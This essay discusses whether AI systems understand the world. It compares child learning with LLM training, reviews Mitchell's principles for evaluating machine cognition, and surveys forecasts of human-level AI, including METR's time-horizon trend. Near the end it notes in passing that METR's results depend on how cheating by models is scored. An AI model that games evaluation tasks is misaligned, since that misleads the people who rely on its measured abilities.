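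Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) criticizes developers for producing "adult" AIs that have absorbed huge amounts of text, instead of raising AI like a child. This is only partly right, because an LLM starts out nearly blank, with random weights, and developers later use people's ratings as rewards. The larger difference is that a child learns by trying things and seeing what happens, whereas an LLM learns mostly by predicting what other people wrote.

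In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued that machines need some starting knowledge, namely intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, the two parts of common sense that infants seem to show early. They also wanted machines to build causal models, make new concepts by combining old ones, and learn how to learn, so that each task makes the next one easier.

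Lake and colleagues' main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After training on 924 hours of play, a deep-learning program reached less than 10% of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. A later version reached 96%, but even improved programs played almost at random after two hours of training. The researchers added that a person who knows the game can immediately play for a different goal, such as the lowest possible score, whereas the program would have to train again.

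Lake had already helped to write a program that learned a new handwritten character from a single example by working out which pen strokes could have produced it. When it had to pick out another example of the character from a set of twenty different characters, it was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for an ordinary deep network. But the programmers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes, so the program could not be used for things that people don't draw.

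LeCun wants machines to learn how the world behaves mainly by watching it. He set out his plan in 2022 and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company around it. In his design, one network turns the visible part of a video into lists of numbers, and a second predicts the lists for the missing part. Predicting these lists instead of every pixel encourages the system to keep what it can predict, such as the path of a ball, and ignore the many details that are both unpredictable and unimportant, such as the position of each leaf on a tree in the wind. To act, the system predicts the results of several possible movements and chooses the one that would bring it closest to its goal.

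V-JEPA 2, which was nearly as accurate as people on the Physion videos, works this way. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide robot arms in two unfamiliar labs, successfully picking up and placing new objects 65% to 80% of the time. This is a good result for learned world models, but it required over sixty times as much video as the roughly 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. Even with that much training, V-JEPA 2's accuracy on questions about impossible events in *IntPhys 2* was close to chance.

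### Children as experimenters

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI researchers should pay more attention to how children explore. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs things, turns them over and tries whatever else he can, often without getting any avocado to eat. Someone who only wanted to eat wouldn't do this, but each attempt gives him evidence about what his actions cause.

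Gopnik compares this to simulated annealing, in which a computer first makes large random jumps between possible solutions and then makes smaller and smaller changes. Young children make the jumps, and adults refine what they already know. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* describes her view that these are different kinds of intelligence, with trade-offs between them. Older people contribute a third kind by caring for others and passing on knowledge. Children can explore, even when it wastes food, because someone else provides their meals.

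Some experiments support her. In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues used a box that lit up when someone put the right blocks on it. After seeing that the box needed two special blocks together, four-year-olds applied this rule to new blocks more readily than adults, who tended to assume that one block would be enough.

Gopnik's claim about machines is harder to defend. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she told an audience in Los Angeles that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new, and added, "Grownups, not so good. Large models, terrible." In 2023 she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy had tested this by asking, for example, how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a round-bottomed teapot, a stove and a ruler, which is similar to a compass but useless here. Children chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. The models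 ranged from about 8% to 76%, with GPT-4 scoring highest. GPT-4, now an old system, was closer to the children than to the worst model.

It is also unclear which part of children's exploration a developer should copy. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. It measured three things a curious player might seek: entropy (the variety of situations the player gets into), information gain (how much the player learns) and empowerment (how much control the player has over what happens next). Only entropy and empowerment were consistently associated with human progress. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

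This could mean that developers should first reward agents for variety and later for control. But players gain control as they make better tools, so the correlation doesn't show that seeking control caused their progress. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that children explored better when they talked to themselves, especially about their goals.

*What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) tells three stories about intelligence, involving a golem, stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay creature that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. Gopnik rejected this story as a picture of today's AI in the Los Angeles talk. In the second story, travellers claim to make soup from stones, and villagers improve it by adding carrots, onions and chicken. An LLM's developers similarly depend on what millions of people have written and on workers who rate its answers.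 Gopnik therefore calls LLMs "cultural technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and groups them with writing, libraries and search engines.

If Gopnik is right, asking whether an LLM understands kidney disease may be like asking whether a medical library does. The comparison explains well where an LLM's knowledge comes from, but less well how GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which no library can do. Gopnik said she would revise her view if a system explored the external world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. Astra did something like this inside the ARC games, although they are far simpler than the world a two-year-old explores.

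### Sixty-one hours with a baby

A network can also learn from what a child saw and heard. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues used recordings from a camera that an Australian boy, Sam, wore on his head between the ages of six and 25 months. They had 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours, and transcripts of what people said to him. They trained a network to give similar lists of numbers to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different lists to frames and words that didn't go together.

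The network then got a word, such as "ball", and four frames to choose from. It was right 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers trained it with the frames and sentences randomly mismatched, it scored 26.7%, so it must have learned from words and objects occurring together. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored 66.7%. On pictures of objects against a white background, however, Sam's network scored only 34.7%.

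The result counts against the idea that a learner needs built-in knowledge of objects to connect words with them. It also shows that a network can learn such connections from little data when someone else chooses the data well. Sam decided where to point his head, and his parents talked about what he was looking at, so the network benefited from Sam's exploration.

Other researchers have since used recordings from more children and tested harder abilities. In 2024, Bria Long, Michael Frank and colleagues released 493 hours of recordings from many children. Networks improved as they trained on more of these recordings, but still did worse than networks trained on curated datasets, especially at vision. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on recordings from Sam and two other children, which did not significantly improve its performance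 on *IntPhys 2*. Networks seem to need surprisingly little data to match some words to objects, but nobody has yet trained one to learn intuitive physics from a few hundred hours of video from a child's viewpoint.

### Sutton's objection

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human insight into machines is usually a mistake. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he wrote, researchers first built in what they knew about the problem, which was satisfying and helped for a while. Progress then leveled off, and eventually others overtook them with search or learning, two general methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. Sutton wanted machines to be able to discover things as people do, without having people's existing discoveries built in.

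Progress since 2018 mostly supports him. Networks trained on text have produced ordinary conversation, which Cyc's hand-written rules never did. Language models also beat the Winograd sentences without hand-written facts about suitcases. Mitchell accepts much of this, and told Quanta Magazine that building human psychology into AI hadn't succeeded the way learning from data had. She was surprised by how far training on human language and images had taken the field, saying "I never would've dreamed it." Her 2018 conclusion about forecasts depended on the premise that larger networks and datasets were unlikely to be enough, and this progress weakens that premise.

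LLMs are not a clear victory for Sutton's lesson, because their training data are full of human insight. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was an open question whether LLMs were an example of the lesson, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. His emphasis on learning from experience puts him closer to Gopnik than to the companies that cite his essay. Lake and colleagues took no position on whether people are born with their proposed ingredients or learn them, and didn't insist on building them into AI systems, so a network that learned intuitive physics from video would satisfy both them and Sutton.

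Defenders of the cognitive approach reply that machines need far more data than children. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes the remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" from Sutskever, who spent years making them larger.

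LeCun points out that this comparison leaves out what children see. By his estimate, a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about this much data:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

Ten trillion tokens of text come to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has received over fifty times as much data. But much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason.

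Evolution may also have done some of the training in advance, but the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. Its roughly three billion letters fit into 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Genes have room for a good way of learning and a few starting assumptions, which is roughly what Lake and colleagues hoped to find.

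Nobody has yet shown how to copy children's efficiency at learning language. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. Many entrants imitated childhood by starting with easier material, which mostly didn't help. The most successful entrants changed the design of the network, and on some tests their models beat ones trained on trillions of words. Children's efficiency shows that better learning methods exist, but imitating childhood may not be the way to find them. Developers who can train on the whole internet can ignore the problem for now, but it still limits a doctor who wants a model to learn about a kidney disease with forty known patients.

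### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

Sutton's objection concerns how to build machines, so it does not apply to Mitchell's second proposal. Psychologists have long had to find out what infants and animals understand without being able to ask them. Their best-known cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people questioning him.

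Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and identify the composer of a piece of music. People suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans also answered when the trainer was away. An official investigation in 1904 found no trickery, and many scientists accepted that a horse could think much as people do.

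The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time. Hans was right about 98% of the time when the questioner knew which number was on a card, and about 8% of the time when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people tensed slightly while they watched the hoof and relaxed at the right number of taps, and that Hans stopped tapping when he noticed the change. People gave these signals without realising it, and Pfungst couldn't fully suppress his own even after he had discovered them.

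The 1904 investigators ruled out fraud but wrongly took that as proof that the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic. Pfungst's controls worked because arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the questioner knows the answer. Asadi and colleagues used similar logic when they removed the pictures from questions about pictures. In both cases the performance was real, and the experiment changed only what people could conclude from it.

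### Mitchell's six principles

In December 2025, Mitchell gave a lecture at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on what AI researchers could learn from such cases. She set out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and repeated them in her 2026 interview with Quanta. The examples below are mostly hers.

1. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that looks as if it is smiling happily is actually terrified.
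2. They should doubt their hypotheses and run controls for other ways of getting the same result, as Pfungst did.
3. They should test new variations of familiar questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.
4. They should ask how a system gets its answers. Many children can recite the numbers before they know what the numbers mean, so a child who counts to ten may still hand over a random handful of sweets when someone asks for three.
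5. They should separate competence from performance, meaning what a system is able to do from what it does on a particular test.
6. They should study errors and publish negative results. When Tom McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely one, although the steps were the same. This suggests that the model was partly guessing what the message would say.

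Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and illustrates it with a dispute about infants. In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that appeared to be trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, which seemed to show that they preferred kind behaviour.

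In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, and wondered whether infants just liked the bouncing. When they made the circle bounce at the bottom instead, infants preferred the shape that had pushed it down. When it bounced in both places, infants had no preference. Hamlin replied in 2015 that changes to the circle's behaviour might have hidden its goal. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with far more infants and found no significant preference.

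The dispute weakens the case for developmental psychology as a model for AI research, since it took 17 years to cast serious doubt on a famous result. AI companies replace their models every few months, and Mitchell complains that people dismiss negative results because a newer model may do better. But controls are much easier to run on models than on infants. Researchers can test a model a thousand times with one detail changed, erase its memory between trials, and rerun the same control on its successor. Mitchell thinks the real obstacles are training and incentives. Her computer science department never offered her a course in experimental method, and reviewers at AI conferences often reject replications because they lack novelty.

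Researchers can't simply give LLMs the tests that psychologists devised for infants, because an LLM's training data probably include descriptions of the experiments and the expected answers. But researchers can adopt the psychologists' habit of asking whether a subject could have passed without the ability being tested, and designing another test to find out.

### Competence and performance

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy once a cloth covers it. He concluded that they didn't understand that hidden objects still exist. Later psychologists argued that young infants might understand this but forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it. Looking-time experiments, such as the one with the swinging screen, avoid the problem because infants don't have to reach for anything.

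Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found a similar effect in small language models in 2024. If a researcher asks a model which of two sentences is grammatical, the model has to understand the question as well as the grammar. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to each sentence. Some small models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability but couldn't answer the question. Testing the models only with the question would have missed what they had learned about grammar.

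A system can also perform well without the underlying competence. Mitchell gives the example of a student who has memorised a textbook solution and fails when the problem changes slightly. She also told Quanta that a chatbot may write a coherent short story and then give strange answers to questions about it. A reader might therefore overestimate the chatbot from the story alone or underestimate it from the answers alone.

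In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that fair tests should place similar constraints on people and machines. A machine may detect changes in a picture that are too faint for human eyes, so researchers could blur the picture for the machine. They could also limit how long people see it. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people adversarial images, which are altered to fool networks, for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations influenced people's answers too, so part of the difference between people and networks had come from giving people time to look.

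Language tests can be unfair in the same way. Earlier studies had concluded that LLMs were worse than people at sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2022 that the people had received instructions and practice but the models had not. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did better than the people had.

In 2024, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two kinds of human-centred bias. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test, without checking whether something else caused the failure. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it doesn't use the human method. Someone with this second bias would say that the network that added with cosines couldn't add because it didn't carry digits, even though it could add pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data. Their second point is a good objection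 to using "humanlike" as the standard for all understanding. Mitchell can reply that human concepts matter in practice, because a system that uses different ones may handle new situations in ways that people don't expect.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI will probably combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one subject. If so, a silly mistake is weaker evidence against a machine's general ability than against a person's, and a brilliant answer is weaker evidence that the machine can also do easier tasks.

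The distinction is easy to abuse, since a company could call every failure a performance problem. That claim becomes testable once someone specifies what interfered with performance. If GPT-5.6 Sol played badly because the harness discarded its reasoning, it should play better when the reasoning is kept, and it did. If a chatbot has the information that the car must be at the car wash but fails to use it, a reminder to describe the situation first should help, and it did. Testing for success without competence instead requires removing whatever else could be producing the answers, as Pfungst did when he stopped Hans from seeing the questioner.

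## Forecasts of human-level AI

Mitchell concluded in 2018 that forecasts that human-level AI is close will fail because AI systems lack understanding. Many forecasters now refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly the same thing, although nearly every forecast defines it differently.

### What understanding implies for dates

If human-level AI requires understanding and current methods can't produce understanding, its arrival depends on an idea nobody has had yet, and extending a trend line won't predict the date. Mitchell took this position in 2018. LeCun takes the same position on LLMs, and many researchers seem to agree. In March 2025, a panel of AAAI, a large society of AI researchers, published a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

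AGI could be near even if it needs a fundamental breakthrough, because someone might make that breakthrough next year. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller survey from October 2026, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. While 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 46.6% thought it already existed or could arrive within two years. Some answers were hard to reconcile, since 22.3% said that AGI existed but only 19.4% said that current methods were enough to build it.

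Hinton and Sutskever have argued that a network has to understand text to predict it very well. If they are right, understanding comes with scale, and present trends can help forecast when AI will reach human level. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Hinton's remark that the largest networks had billions of connections and the brain has trillions, but "I'm sure the hardware people will fix that." Scale may not keep growing as it has. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports an international panel's conclusion that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running into limits on data and computing power. Developers were therefore turning to reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer.

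Machines might also match people at most work without understanding any of it, as chess programs did at chess. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. On this view, the barrier of meaning doesn't affect when human-level AI will arrive. Most forecasters adopt this view in practice, because they define human-level AI by the work a system can do. But a lack of understanding could make that work unreliable, and employers who need reliable work would then have to wait longer.

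### Whether the forecasts Mitchell rejected came true

In 2018 Mitchell was "certain" that two forecasts would fall short. One came from Mark Zuckerberg, who said in 2015 that Facebook aimed to "get better than human level at all of the primary human senses" within five to ten years. He counted language and general cognition among those senses. Ten years later, the best models still scored far below adults on the simple visual questions in *BabyVision*, so no company had reached that goal for vision.

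In 2008, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that "human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". The mid-2020s are nearly over, and researchers disagree about whether he was right because they define "human level" differently.

The case that he was right comes from the *Nature* comment of February 2026, in which Chen and colleagues argued that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They start from an informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out how they apply it. No individual knows everything or avoids all mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. Chen and colleagues sort the behavioural evidence into three levels:

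- At the Turing-test level, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that LLMs have reached the expert level, and point out that hardly any people reach the superhuman one.

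Several critics object that the conclusion depends on the choice of definition. Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require a machine to handle tasks involving movement and the physical world. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. Salvaggio traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mind is whatever behaves in the right way.

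Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen's group has weakened the original meaning of AGI, which required a system to be flexible and reliable in unfamiliar situations. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007, the year before Legg's forecast, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think LLMs fall short of this definition because they lack lasting goals, have trouble with long tasks, and rely on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes.

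Chen and colleagues reply to a similar objection by comparing LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, who could be intelligent despite answering only when asked. That is a reasonable use of the word "intelligent", but the Oracle would do badly under Legg and Hutter's definition, since most goals require more than answering questions. GPT-6 Astra, which pursued goals in games it hadn't seen before, comes closer to meeting that definition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote before Astra, so their description of what LLMs lack may be partly out of date.

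They also report an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This weakness matters to anyone who relies on a model's judgement. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this evidence is less convincing because companies can take years to adopt a machine that can already do the work.

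Legg's forecast came true on time by Chen and colleagues' standard, but as of late 2026 it has not come true by the standard of replacing people in most jobs. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so he no longer seemed sure of the earlier date. Mitchell therefore has the better argument on most definitions, but "certain" was too strong. In 1985, by contrast, nobody published a serious case that Herbert Simon's prediction of machines doing any human work had just come true.

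### Mitchell's four fallacies

Simon was one of many early optimists. In 1961 Claude Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, and a few years later Minsky expected researchers to solve most of the problem of AI "within a generation". Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when the promised systems failed to appear. In 2021 Mitchell blamed this cycle partly on four fallacies, each of which can now be tested against later events.

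One fallacy is the belief that any progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3. She seems to have been right about Deep Blue and Watson, whose methods did not lead to anything general. But developers built today's models by extending GPT-3's basic method with more computation and further training. These models may still fall short of human-level AI, but GPT-3 was a much better first step than the monkey comparison suggests.

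Mitchell also warned against assuming that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match one-year-olds at perception and movement. His observation has held up well for vision. A model can win a gold medal in mathematics and still be unable to trace a rope through its crossings. But Mitchell listed "carrying on a conversation" among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, and LLMs now do it fluently. One likely reason is that people have left an enormous written record of what they say to each other, but no comparable record of how they move their eyes and hands.

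Self-driving cars, her opening example of a failed promise, are also a mixed case. *Business Insider* had predicted ten million on the road by 2020. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, which is far short of that prediction but more than the forecast's critics might have expected.

Mitchell's warning about names has held up best. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers who labelled part of a program "UNDERSTAND" could fool themselves about what it did. He suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it understood something. Mitchell applied his complaint to benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Bean and colleagues' later review of LLM benchmarks supports her. In 2026 she told Riley that people were still describing AI systems in humanlike terms, such as "devious", and that politicians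 were making policy on that basis. A misleading name is a good reason to doubt what a score measures, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow.

The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine with enough computing power and the right software would need no body. Mitchell cited research suggesting that people build abstract concepts on bodily experience, and that emotions and social life are also part of intelligence. So far, LLMs have improved at mathematics, programming and conversation without a body. Chen and colleagues add that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, though he is an imperfect example because he grew up with a healthy body before he became ill. Some forecasters avoid the problem by leaving physical work out of their definitions of human-level AI.

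In 2021 Mitchell also expected the cycle of booms and collapses to continue. AI has not had another collapse since, although Smith describes a panel that reports fears of a financial bubble.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The fallacies were meant to explain why people expect too much too soon, but recent forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, had given it 2.3%.

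The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of researchers by the organisation AI Impacts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecast of the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The table shows how much the milestones in these forecasts differ.

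| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median), if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median), on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | AI can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 (50% chance) |
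| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply | 2098 (50% chance) |
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The institute's definition is stricter than the table shows. The system must outperform the professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The 2050 date applies only if that happens, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. Because the panel has to agree, a long dispute about what counts as outperforming a professional could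 also delay the date.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis used 1,580 replies. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved closer, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

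The 56-year gap between AI Impacts' two dates is a good reason not to rely heavily on either. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The researchers don't know why the answers differ so much. People may imagine a list of separate tasks when asked about tasks, but picture a nurse or a plumber dealing with whatever comes up when asked about occupations. If so, the question about occupations may prompt them to think of the unfamiliar situations that Mitchell emphasises.

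All of these dates could be too late if experts are still underestimating progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that the program Lean can check. A blog post is weak evidence for such an extraordinary result. If the proof holds up, it will be hard to dismiss as Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed some of the Erdős problems, by saying they may have stayed open because few people had tried them.

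### METR's time horizon

The AI Futures forecast is much earlier than the others, partly because the group has relied on METR's time horizon. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve like this one to its results on a set of mostly software tasks:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

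In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated in April that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo moved his date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He had thought this would require an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered the task length to one year.

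That threefold change is only about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his rate. The shape of the trend matters more. In May the best measured model, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 9.3 more doublings, or until the middle of 2029 at a steady four months each. A forecaster who predicts an earlier date has to expect the doublings to speed up.

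The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected much slower progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos result nearly reached that figure on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median forecast for an eight-hour horizon was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

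Forecasters who follow the trend closely have made mistakes too. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Progress on its measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as they had forecast, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Members of the group moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*).

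They moved their forecasts earlier again in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the part about possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence on whether the acceleration will last.

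Mitchell's premise that human-level AI needs new ideas no longer implies a long wait if AI takes over AI research, since AI systems might find those ideas. But anyone who thinks these systems lack the understanding needed to find them will expect automated research to stall at the same barrier.

### Success half the time

METR uses a 50% success rate partly because it can estimate the horizon more precisely there than at a very high success rate, but few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of the assigned tasks. METR put the Mythos preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, about five times its 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours and the curve keeps its shape, the model's 99% horizon would be about four minutes. This estimate is rough, because a few faulty tasks could distort the result at that level, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required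 success rate.

AI Futures recognises this weakness in its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's figures also depend heavily on how it scores cheating.

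This trend could test Mitchell's claim that reliability requires understanding. If a lack of understanding causes errors that scale can't remove, the 50% horizon should keep growing while the 99% horizon hardly changes. The doubling of the best 80% horizon in the spring of 2026 is some evidence against her claim, because it shows that models were becoming more reliable on long tasks.

METR's tasks, however, have clear instructions and usually a program that checks the result, while Mitchell worried about situations that nobody had prepared the system for. A better test would measure the 80% and 99% horizons on ordinary tasks, then measure them again after changing details in ways that wouldn't trouble a skilled person. If the horizons fell sharply, that would be a reason to expect human-level work later than METR's trend suggests.
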